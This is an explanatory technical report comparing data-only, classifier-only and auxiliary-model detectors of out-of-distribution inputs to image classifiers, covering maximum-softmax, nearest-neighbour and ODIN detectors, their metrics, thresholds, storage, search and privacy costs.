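# Data-only, classifier-only and auxiliary-model detectors of out-of-distribution inputs: cost, tuning and reliability

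## The three kinds of detector and how they are compared

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike the data a machine learning model was trained on. The problem is most serious for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier for cats and dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, often with high probability. The same thing happens when someone at a hospital gives a wrist X-ray to a model for chest X-rays. The common remedy is a detector, a second procedure that runs alongside the classifier and either accepts the input or flags it for a person to review.

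An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, comes from any other distribution. A single image does not reveal which distribution it came from, so a detector computes a proxy, the detector score S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. It flags the input if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for image detectors, uses this form of the rule, in which a higher score means a more unusual input. Other papers reverse the sign of the score, which only reverses the inequality. The hard parts are finding a score that separates ID from OOD inputs and choosing λ.

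### Why a classifier gives a confident answer to anything

Suppose, for example, that a small classifier sorts images into three classes, cat, dog and truck. Most of its layers turn the pixels into a short vector of numbers called features, which are the activations of an inner layer (usually the last before the output). This classifier has three features, while large networks have thousands. The final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Each logit is normally a weighted sum of all the features plus a constant, but here it is twice one feature to keep the arithmetic short.

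A photograph of a cat produces the features (2, 1, 0) and so the logits (4, 2, 0). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63, so the output is 87% cat, 12% dog and a little under 2% truck. The three probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, and the classifier has no output for "none of these".

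Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that, because softmax uses an exponential, small additions to the logits produce large changes in the probabilities, so near-equal probabilities are rare even for nonsense inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

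Overconfidence far from the training data can be proved for ReLU networks, which replace negative activations with zero. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) considers a straight line outwards from the origin. Beyond some distance the line stays in one region, so the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing and the top probability tends to 100%. This holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights in that region. The small classifier shows the mechanism, since doubling the cat's features to (4, 2, 0) raises its probability from 87% to 98%. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not strictly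 cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. By contrast, the same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distance to stored training points, return nearly even probabilities far from the data.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training rewards a network only for features that separate the training classes from each other, and that these features may be useless for separating those classes from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped heavily with those of the cats, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell them apart.

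Even so, the simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging an input when its highest softmax probability falls below a cut-off. (In the convention above, the detector score is the negative of that probability.) They reasoned that outliers tend to get a lower top probability than correctly classified ID inputs, even when both probabilities are high. With a cut-off of 60%, the rule gets two of the small classifier's inputs right and two wrong.

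| Input | Features | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Highest probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 87% | accepted |
| Cat and dog in one picture (ID) | 2, 2, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 50% | flagged: false alarm |
| Random pattern (OOD) | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 1, 0.8, 0 | 46% | flagged |
| Aeroplane (OOD) | 0.5, 0, 4 | 1, 0, 8 | 99.9% | accepted: miss |

Both errors occur because the highest probability measures doubt about *which* class applies. An ID picture can be ambiguous between classes, while the classifier can confidently assign an outlier to one class.

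### What each kind of detector needs

Many other scores are possible, and they differ a good deal in what an engineer needs to compute them. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) sorted detectors by these requirements to compare them on medical images.

A data-only detector uses stored examples and no trained network. The usual one is nearest neighbours, which keeps a sample of training images, measures how far a new image lies from the closest of them, and flags the new image if that distance is large.

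A classifier-only detector works from the outputs or features of the existing classifier. Examples are the maximum-softmax rule and two more elaborate detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN adjusts the input and the softmax, then takes the top probability. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from those of each class. Classifier-only detectors generally need less storage than a file of images, but they require the main model to be a classifier.

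An auxiliary-model detector uses a second network, trained on ID data for a task other than classification. This task is typically reconstruction. An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow layer and rebuilds it, and the detector treats a poorly rebuilt image as suspicious. Training this network is significant extra work when a classifier is already available, but the detector works just as well with a regression model, which has no classes.

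This division depends on what a detector uses, not on its formula. Cao and colleagues therefore classify a nearest-neighbour rule differently depending on whether it runs on raw pixels, the classifier's features or an autoencoder's features. Many papers instead distinguish post-hoc detectors, which an engineer adds to a trained network without retraining it, from methods that change the training itself. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) argue in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that post-hoc detectors are practical because they save the resources retraining would use and leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers lowered its accuracy on altered examples of its own classes by more than ten percentage points.

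### Three types of novelty

"Any other distribution" includes cases as different as a cat photograph in an X-ray system and a patient with a rare disease. Cao and colleagues separated inputs unrelated to the task, inputs prepared wrongly, and inputs unseen because of selection bias in the training data. Most researchers now use other terms. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a later medical benchmark, matches these categories to far-OOD, covariate shift and near-OOD. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a survey, uses a third set of terms.

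| Input to a model for frontal chest X-rays | Name in 2020 | Usual name today | Name in the survey by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a cat; an X-ray of a wrist | unrelated | far-OOD | contextual shift |
| A blurred X-ray; a side view | wrongly prepared | covariate shift | covariate shift |
| A correctly taken X-ray showing a disease absent from training | unseen through selection bias | near-OOD | semantic shift |

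The borders are less clear than the table implies. Suppose an X-ray model is given a CT scan of a patient with a lung condition that the model covers. The disease is the same and only the appearance has changed, so on the strict definition this is covariate shift. Hong and colleagues call it contextual shift instead, arguing that any output of an X-ray model on a CT slice is meaningless. Gutbrod and colleagues place CT scans of the brain in their near-OOD group. For ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted outlier sets into near and far by how hard they were to detect, not by meaning. Near-OOD is therefore the harder group on that benchmark partly because of how the groups were defined.

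Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should not, because a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog and a good classifier should label it. When they counted corrupted and restyled pictures as ID, most detectors became much worse at detecting new classes, which suggests that the scores respond to image style as well as content. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detectors should flag covariate shift in medicine, where training data are scarce and nobody can assume that a model will work on images from a new scanner. The sensible answer seems to depend on whether the classifier still works on the altered images, which a hospital can check by testing it on some labelled ones.

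### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure because a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate when one input in a thousand is an outlier. Researchers rely on two other measures instead.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two outliers score 0.4 and 0.9. The outlier has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an outlier and an ID input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing scores but rather uninformative about what a deployed detector will do.

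FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and random flagging gives 95%. The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) spells out that this treats ID as the positive class, so an accepted outlier is a false positive. Published tables need some care because Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class. Taken literally, the name then describes a different number, the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

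The maximum-softmax baseline did well on the original image tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 95% for separating CIFAR-10 images (small pictures in ten classes) from photographs of scenes. For separating digits from random noise, the AUROC was 90%. The digit classifier's average confidence on the noise was 91%, but it was even more confident on most real digits. The original tests also showed that the baseline was weaker on text. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, gave web-log text an average top probability of 93%, and the AUROC was 61%.

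The baseline has done less well in larger tests. With a standard ImageNet classifier, Zhang and colleagues measured its AUROC at 76.02% on near-OOD images and 85.23% on far-OOD images. The best post-hoc detector on the same classifier reached 78.17% and 95.74%. Years of work on better scores had therefore added about two points on near-OOD images and ten on far-OOD ones. The baseline's relative performance depends on which outliers are in the test, which may explain why Li and colleagues still call it highly competitive while Krumpl and colleagues, who ran 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of one network, rank it towards the bottom.

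Krumpl and colleagues also tested how well the baseline separates outliers from ID images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and from those it had got wrong. The AUROC was 90.72% for the correctly labelled images and 67.70% for the mislabelled ones. A low top probability is therefore largely a sign of a likely mistake, and the baseline is poor at telling mistakes from novelty. Ambiguous images cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues took ID images that contain objects from several classes, like the cat and dog in the table above, and found that scores based on the logits separated them from outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 of such scores was over 60%, so most outliers went undetected. With a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, FPR95 was above 92% on question-and-answer pairs, which is barely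 better than flagging at random.

### Setting the threshold

An engineer can set the threshold λ from ID data alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes the usual practice of choosing λ so that a high share of ID data, such as 95%, is accepted. With 5,000 held-out ID images, the engineer sorts their scores and places λ so that the 250 most anomalous are wrongly flagged as outliers. This fixes the false-alarm rate as long as incoming ID data resemble the held-out set, but it does not show how many outliers the detector will catch.

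The alternative is to collect tuning outliers, which are labelled OOD examples, and pick the threshold that best separates them from ID data. Many detectors have further settings, which engineers often choose in the same way. The success of this approach depends heavily on how closely the tuning outliers resemble those that appear later. Cao and colleagues consider it too optimistic to tune and test on two halves of the same outlier collection, so they used a different collection for each. Zhang and colleagues likewise use separate classes for tuning and test outliers, and they criticise earlier work for choosing settings on the test outliers themselves. The concern is justified, because when Li and colleagues selected the features that best exposed one set of outliers, detection of that set improved but detection of other sets got worse.

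Outliers may be very rare among the inputs a detector receives, so most of its flags can be false alarms. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are outliers. The threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 30%. That is a respectable figure, since Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, measured 34.7% for the maximum-softmax baseline on a fairly easy test with small images. Each day the detector flags 5% of the 9,990 ID inputs, which is about 500 false alarms. It also flags 7 of the 10 outliers and misses the other 3. Between one and two of every 100 flags are therefore genuine.

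A better score would hardly help at this threshold. With an FPR95 of zero, the detector would catch all 10 outliers but still raise about 500 false alarms, because the threshold was set in advance to reject 5% of ID inputs. Cutting the false alarms to 10 a day means accepting 99.9% of ID inputs, and FPR95 does not measure how many outliers would pass at that threshold. If outliers are common, most flags are right. With 1,000 outliers among the 10,000 inputs, the original detector catches 700 and raises 450 false alarms.

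Benchmarks tend to look like the second case. Outliers made up two-thirds of the images when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR-10 against scenes, and half of each test set used by Cao and colleagues. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. That measure accounts for the share of outliers in the test set, but the share in deployment is unknown, as Krumpl and colleagues note.

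### What a detector costs

Researchers routinely report these error rates but much less often report what a detector requires; Zhang and colleagues found very few papers that consider time or storage. Five requirements matter. Setup computing is the work of training and tuning the detector, including any second network. Run computing is the extra work for each input after setup. Storage is whatever must stay in memory, which can raise a privacy problem as well as a hardware one if it consists of patients' images. Extra data means anything beyond the training set, especially outliers used for tuning. The last requirement is the number of settings to tune, which matters because each one must be chosen using data and can be chosen badly.

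To make resource requirements concrete, this report uses ResNet-50 as its running example. ResNet-50 is a widely used image network with 50 layers, trained here on the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet. Each image measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. The network reduces these to 2,048 features and then to 1,000 logits, one per class. It labels about 76% of ID test images correctly. Researchers have tested most post-hoc detectors on ResNet-50, so resource requirements and error rates can refer to the same network, although far stronger image models exist.

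For the maximum-softmax baseline, with a threshold set on ID data alone, the bill is short.

| Cost item | Maximum softmax on the ResNet-50 example |
|---|---|
| Setup computing | one pass of 5,000 held-out images through the classifier |
| Run computing | finding the largest of 1,000 probabilities already computed |
| Storage | one number, the threshold |
| Extra data | no outliers; only the held-out ID images |
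| Settings to tune | the threshold |

Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that the baseline added almost nothing to the classifier's running time, while some others took orders of magnitude longer. A slower detector is worth using only if it catches enough additional outliers to justify the extra time.

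## Nearest-neighbour distance on raw images and on learned features

The maximum-softmax baseline adds little computation because it reuses the classifier's output. A nearest-neighbour detector instead compares each new input with stored training examples. It requires no training and no assumptions about the shape of the ID distribution, but the examples must stay in memory and every new input requires a search through them.

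The algorithm has four steps:

1. Store a set of ID examples, the reference set, each as a list of numbers.
2. Compute the distance from the new input to every stored example. The usual measure is Euclidean distance: subtract one list from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
3. Sort the distances and keep the k smallest.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance, or the mean of the k smallest, as the detector score, and flag the input if the score reaches the threshold.

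The nearest-neighbour score can be either the k-th smallest distance or the mean of the k smallest distances. If k is 3 and the smallest distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the k-th distance is 0.7 and the mean is 0.4. Most later work builds on *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, by Yiyou Sun and colleagues, which uses the k-th distance. *Catalyst* (2026) uses the mean. Sun and colleagues tried both on ImageNet and found that they performed about equally well.

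The threshold can be set from the reference set itself, without held-out images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes scoring each stored example by the distance to its own k-th neighbour, then setting the threshold on those scores in the usual way. Held-out images are probably safer when the distances are between a network's features. The network has already been fitted to the reference images, so it may place them closer together than new ones, which would make the threshold too strict.

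### Why pixel distance weakens on large, varied images

On raw images, the stored numbers are pixel values and the detector is data-only. Each image in the ResNet-50 example is a list of 150,528 numbers, and distances between lists that long differ little relative to their average. If every image consisted of d random numbers between 0 and 1, each number would add 1/6 on average to the squared distance between two images. The average distance would then be about the square root of d/6, while the spread around it would hardly change with d.

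| Numbers per image | Average distance between two random images | Spread (standard deviation) | Spread as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 784 (28 by 28 pixels, grey) | 11.4 | 0.24 | 2.1% |
| 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels, colour) | 22.6 | 0.24 | 1.1% |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 pixels, colour) | 158.4 | 0.24 | 0.15% |

Distances between images vary widely when each image consists of two numbers, but proportionally much less when it consists of 150,528. If those numbers were random, the nearest of 1.28 million images would be less than 1% closer than the average one, so being the nearest would mean rather little.

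Distances between real photographs vary more than the table suggests because, unlike random numbers, neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Even a narrow spread does not rule out detection, since an outlier only has to fall outside it. The bigger problem is that pixel distance counts every difference equally, whether or not it relates to the content. Brightening a whole photograph by a tenth of the pixel range moves it a distance of 38.8. Adding an unfamiliar object that covers 1% of the picture and changes each pixel value there by half the range moves it only 19.4. The lighting change therefore appears twice as unusual as the new object.

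Variety in the training data makes this worse. If all the training images are centred digits, a new digit has a close neighbour and the threshold can be tight. If they show 1,000 kinds of object against varied backgrounds, even an ID image is far from its nearest neighbour, and the threshold must be loose enough to accept it. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) shows this pattern in a test where nearest-neighbour distance on pixels was competitive on images of 784 numbers but fell towards chance on larger ones.

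### The same rule on a classifier's features

A classifier's features remove much of this irrelevant variation, because training leads the network to give pictures of the same class similar features whatever the lighting. Sun and colleagues take the feature vector from the layer before the logits and normalise it to length one. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Since the classifier computes these features anyway, this is a classifier-only detector.

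Normalising the feature vectors to length one is essential. Suppose the reference set for the cat, dog and truck classifier described earlier contains a cat with features (2, 1, 0). A second cat has features (4, 1.5, 0), and a random pattern has (0.5, 0.4, 0). Without normalisation, the second cat is 2.06 away from the stored cat, farther than the random pattern at 1.62. After normalisation the distances are 0.10 and 0.21, so the second cat is closer. Sun and colleagues observed the same problem on ImageNet, where ID images tend to produce longer feature vectors than outliers do, so the distances between ID images can be large. Normalising lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points. It also makes Euclidean and cosine distance rank neighbours identically, because the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length one is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them.

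On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, with a random 1% of ImageNet as the reference set, Sun and colleagues measured the following FPR95 values.

| Outliers | Maximum softmax | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 54.99% | 59.08% |
| SUN (scenes) | 70.83% | 69.53% |
| Places (scenes) | 73.99% | 77.09% |
| Textures (close-ups of surfaces and patterns) | 68.00% | 11.56% |
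| Average | 66.95% | 54.32% |

The average improves by more than 12 points, but all of that gain comes from the textures. On the other three sets together, the detector is slightly worse than the baseline. This may be because scenes and animals contain shapes the classifier has learned, so their features lie close to those of the training images, while a close-up of a woven surface doesn't closely match any class. Nearest-neighbour distance on these features therefore helps little when the expected inputs are photographs of unfamiliar objects.

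The results are much better if the network's training encourages compact classes. Supervised contrastive training pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes the classes apart. With a ResNet-50 trained this way, the average FPR95 fell to 39.18%, again with 1% of the data. However, this requires retraining the network (here for 700 passes through ImageNet), so the detector is no longer post-hoc.

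Sun and colleagues also justify the score statistically. If k of the n stored vectors lie within a distance r of the new one, the density of ID data at that point is roughly k/n divided by the volume of the region of radius r. For normalised features with m numbers, the volume is proportional to r to the power m − 1, so a large r means a low density. They prove that a threshold on r gives the same decisions as the optimal classifier built from the estimated densities, provided that outliers are equally likely everywhere that ID density is low. That condition leaves out the hardest cases, since near-OOD inputs may lie beside the ID data or among them. With 2,048 features, a 1% increase in r divides the density estimate by about 700 million, so the score can rank inputs but is no use as a probability.

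### Features from a separate encoder

The features can also come from an encoder, a network that turns images into vectors and is independent of the classifier. The detector then needs a second model in memory and a second pass for each input, but it does not depend on the quality of the classifier's features. A popular encoder is DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Nearest-neighbour detection on DINOv2 features comes closest to an auxiliary-model detector, except that the encoder is already trained and its training used no ID data chosen for the task.

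Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, stored DINOv2 features of ImageNet images and applied the neighbour rule without adapting the encoder. The average FPR95 on outliers from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures was 29.27%, against 54.32% for the ResNet-50 features above. Part of the gap comes from the type of network. Sun and colleagues also tested an ImageNet classifier with a vision transformer, the same general design as DINOv2, and its four results average 38%. That leaves about nine points for the encoder's different training. On two further sets with images very similar to the ImageNet classes, Zhao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 8.9%, which is surprisingly low for outliers of that kind. DINOv2's 142 million training images may well include pictures resembling the test outliers, which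 would make the outliers easier to separate.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on the ImageNet classes, detection got worse on three of the four outlier sets. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that training a model to separate known classes discards information that does not help separate them.

The neighbour rule can also be written as a count. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) does this with a detector called embedding density, which accepts an image if at least N stored images lie within a distance L of it. This is equivalent to the k-th-distance rule with k = N, because at least N neighbours lie within L exactly when the N-th distance is no more than L. Kazanskii and Kasianov first used the detector to filter out images that a classifier was likely to mislabel, and tuned N and L for that purpose on labelled images. They scored each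 encoder by how much of the possible gain in accuracy the filter achieved. For a ResNet-50 classifier, DINOv2 with 768 features reached 0.446, while MobileNet-V2, a small ImageNet classifier with 1,000 features, reached 0.189. Comparing encoders of equal size, they attribute most of DINOv2's advantage to its broader training data, so the number of features matters less than what they represent.

Embedding density did less well as an outlier detector. Its AUROC was 85% on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. With a ResNet-101 classifier, ODIN reached 89% and the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, reached 90%. The detectors ran on different networks, so Kazanskii and Kasianov warn against treating this as a controlled comparison. They also kept only the ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet, so the test measures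 covariate shift rather than detection of new classes. On ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs of the ImageNet classes, all the detectors were close to chance. This is arguably the right outcome, since those photographs are meant to resemble the originals.

### Storage and search costs

For the ResNet-50 example, the 1,281,167 training images take up 193 GB at one byte per value. Their features, at 2,048 four-byte numbers per image, take up 10.5 GB. *CORE* (2026) reports about 10 GB for a full ImageNet index and 8 MB for its own detector, which stores one vector per class. Comparing a new feature vector with one stored vector takes 2,048 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), so searching all the stored vectors takes 2.6 billion. ResNet-50 itself needs about 4 billion to process an image, so the search increases the total arithmetic by more than half. On raw pixels,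 the search would take almost 50 times as much arithmetic as the classifier.

| Reference set | Storage | Multiply-adds per exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| All raw images, 8 bits per value | 193 GB | 193 billion |
| All ResNet-50 features, 32 bits | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
| All ResNet-50 features, 16 bits | 5.2 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Random 1% of ResNet-50 features, 32 bits | 105 MB | 26 million |
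| All DINOv2 features (768 per image), 32 bits | 3.9 GB | 1 billion, plus a pass through the encoder |

The only setup is to pass the reference images through the network once. Sun and colleagues measured 7 milliseconds per image for ResNet-50, or two and a half hours for the full training set and a minute and a half for 1% of it.

The simplest way to reduce storage and search time is to keep a random 1% of ImageNet, which does not appear to worsen detection. Average FPR95 was 54.68% with the full set and 54.32% with 1%. Searching the full set raised the time per image from 7.04 to 10.31 milliseconds, while searching 1% added no measurable time, so there seems to be little reason to store the full set.

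Storing each number in the reference set in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory it needs. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, where a system turns rotated or distorted images upright by searching for the position with the least anomalous score. The system scores each image many times, so the score's running time matters. They compared the running times of about twenty scores with that of the energy score, which took 0.89 milliseconds per image on handwritten digits and 35.84 milliseconds on three-dimensional shapes. The nearest-neighbour score added 26% to the time on digits and 4% on shapes. A variant of it added less than 5% with a subset of ImageNet as the reference set. For the small digit classifier, memory use grew proportionally more than running time, from 18.7 to 229.7 MB even at 16 bits.

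That variant compares an input only with stored examples of the class the classifier predicts. In the ResNet-50 example, this could cut the search a thousandfold, to about 2.6 million multiply-adds. The code that Lindner and colleagues used computes all the distances before discarding most of them, so it did not reduce the computation in this way.

Other measurements are less favourable. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), nearest neighbours took 258 seconds to process five outlier sets, while ViM, which stores only the main directions in which the features vary, took 54 seconds. The overhead evidently depends on the size of the reference set, the speed of the classifier and the quality of the code, so engineers should measure it on their own system.

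Approximate search avoids comparing the input with every stored vector. A common method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours in advance. The search starts at one vector and repeatedly moves to whichever linked vector is closer to the input. Its running time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of stored vectors, so doubling the reference set adds only a little work. On a laptop processor, Kazanskii and Kasianov measured 0.003 seconds for such a search through 1.28 million DINOv2 features, compared with 0.05 seconds for computing the new image's features. The encoder is therefore the real expense. (At 0.05 seconds an image, encoding ImageNet should take about 18 hours, although they report 39.)

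Approximate search sometimes misses a true neighbour and returns a distance that is too large. These errors can cause false alarms but not missed outliers, and setting the threshold with the same approximate index largely compensates for them. Approximate search may not be faster on small reference sets. Lindner and colleagues saw no speed-up from the FAISS search library on handwritten digits, so they kept the exhaustive search.

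### Choosing k and the reference set

With k = 1, the score depends on a single stored example, so one corrupted image in the reference set can make similar outliers look in-distribution. With a large k, valid inputs from small groups can look like outliers. If the reference set contains 50 images of a rare kind and k is 100, the hundredth neighbour of a new image of that kind belongs to another group, and the detector may flag the image even though it is valid.

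Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 on ImageNet. The best was 1,000 with the full training set and 10 with 1% of it. Both are a little under 80% of the average number of stored images per class, which suggests that k should grow in proportion to the reference set. *MahaVar* (2026) also used 1% of the training data but settled on smaller values, 3 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Kazanskii and Kasianov found that 1 was best for most encoders, but 24 was best for ResNet-50 combined with their strongest DINOv2 encoder.

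These choices also qualify the claim that the method needs no outliers. The threshold comes from ID data alone, but *MahaVar* selects k by its AUROC on validation data, which requires outliers of some kind. An engineer without any could scale k to the class size, as above, though this may not give the best value.

The reference set need not be a random sample. *Federated Coreset Subsampling for Distributed Memory Banks* (2026) explains the greedy selection used in PatchCore, an image anomaly detector. It starts with a few random vectors, then repeatedly adds the vector farthest from all those already chosen until the set reaches a target size. The resulting set, called a coreset, covers the whole range of the data with few examples. But always choosing the farthest vector favours unusual examples over typical ones. *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for defects in battery electrodes, therefore adds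 a preference for vectors in dense regions. With 5% of the vectors, its false-alarm rate was 54.3% at the threshold that catches 95% of defects. The plain greedy method's lowest rate at any size tested was 56.6%, with 20% of the vectors. The smaller set also cut the time per electrode from 23.39 to 13.12 milliseconds, but the detector remained inaccurate, with false alarms on more than half of the good electrodes.

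Liu and colleagues found a related problem on ImageNet. Some training images have features far from the average, and near-OOD inputs can be closer to these than ordinary ID inputs are. Their remedy, Feature Bank Enhancement, keeps the extreme vectors but limits their values. For each feature, it computes the average over the reference set and limits deviation from that average, setting the limit so that a chosen percentage of stored values fall within it. Any value beyond the limit is moved back to it. If a feature averages 1 and the maximum deviation is 2, a stored value of 7 becomes 3. This lowered the FPR95 of nearest neighbours by 5.65 points on iNaturalist, which Liu and colleagues class as near-OOD, and added about four seconds to the 258 seconds. It also adds a setting, the percentage, which leaves extreme values in place if it is too high and erases useful information if it is too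 low.

NNGuide brings the classifier's confidence back into the score. It multiplies the input's energy score by its average similarity to the nearest stored examples, giving more weight to examples on which the classifier was confident. This restores some of the information about feature length that normalisation discards. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, NNGuide cut FPR95 from 30.40% to 12.19% on the unfamiliar animals and plants of iNaturalist, but raised it from 15.57% to 24.73% on textures, the one kind of outlier on which plain neighbours had a large advantage. NNGuide took as long to run as plain neighbours because the search is the same.

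### The privacy cost of keeping training data

A nearest-neighbour detector needs its reference set to run, so deploying it also means deploying part of the training data. For a data-only detector in a hospital, this means copying patients' images to every machine that runs the model. Stored features are less revealing to look at, but they are not anonymous, because anyone who has them and the network can pass an X-ray through the network and check for an exact match, which shows that the patient was in the training data. With k = 1, the detector score alone may be enough, because a stored image has a distance of zero from itself.

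Subsampling the reference set reduces the number of people affected but doesn't protect those who remain in it. Coreset selection may even increase the risk, because it tends to keep unusual examples, and unusual patients are the easiest to identify. *Federated Coreset Subsampling for Distributed Memory Banks* adapts the selection to federated learning, in which several sites build a model together without pooling their raw data, but the coreset is still a subset of the original feature vectors, each of which comes from a real image. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can easily remove that patient's vectors from the reference set and recompute the threshold, whereas removing the patient's influence from the encoder or classifier may require retraining it.

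## ODIN: softmax confidence with temperature and input perturbation

ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks") is a post-hoc, classifier-only detector. Liang and colleagues adapted it from the maximum-softmax baseline by dividing the logits by a large number and altering the input slightly before scoring it. ODIN keeps no training data, so it avoids the storage requirements and privacy risks of a nearest-neighbour reference set.

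Dividing the logits is called temperature scaling. If f_i(x) is the logit of class i for input x and T is the temperature, the highest softmax probability becomes

S(x; T) = max_i [ exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T) ]

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities closer together but leaves the classes in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change. The alteration of the input, called input perturbation, is

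x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the logarithm of the top probability changes as each pixel value increases. ODIN uses only the gradient's sign, moving each pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε to raise the top probability. The idea comes from adversarial examples, where a similar step lowers the probability of the correct label to force a mistake. ODIN takes the step in the opposite direction and doesn't require the correct label.

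For each input, the detector works as follows:

1. Run the classifier, divide the logits by T and find the highest probability.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient of its logarithm for every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by ε.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image, divide the new logits by T and accept the input if S(x̃; T) is above a threshold.

An accepted input keeps the label that the classifier gave the unaltered image.

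### What a high temperature does

Engineers also use temperature scaling to make a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this takes much lower temperatures. ODIN typically uses T = 1000, which brings every probability close to one divided by the number of classes. The scores are then useless as probabilities, but they rank inputs differently than scores at T = 1 do. For example, suppose a three-class network produces logits (10, 5, −9) for one input and (10, 4, 4) for another. The second input has the higher maximum probability at T = 1 (0.995 versus 0.993), but the first has the higher one at T = 1000 (0.336 versus 0.335).

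| Temperature | Top probability, logits (10, 5, −9) | Top probability, logits (10, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9933 | 0.9951 |
| 2 | 0.9241 | 0.9094 |
| 10 | 0.5694 | 0.4767 |
| 100 | 0.3599 | 0.3468 |
| 1000 | 0.3360 | 0.3347 |

The second input has the higher score at T = 1, but the order reverses at a temperature of about 1.4. At T = 1, the softmax almost ignores the −9, because its exponential is tiny, and the result depends mainly on how close the runners-up are to the top logit. At a high temperature, exp(z/T) is roughly 1 + z/T, so every logit counts in proportion to its size. With N classes, the score becomes approximately

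S(x; T) ≈ (1/N) · (1 + (top logit − mean logit)/T)

The mean logits are 2 and 6, so the gaps are 8 and 4, and the formula gives 0.3360 and 0.3347, matching the table. Once the score depends only on this gap, raising the temperature further has almost no effect. Liang and colleagues found in tests that the improvement levelled off above T = 100, and proved that the error rate tends to a constant.

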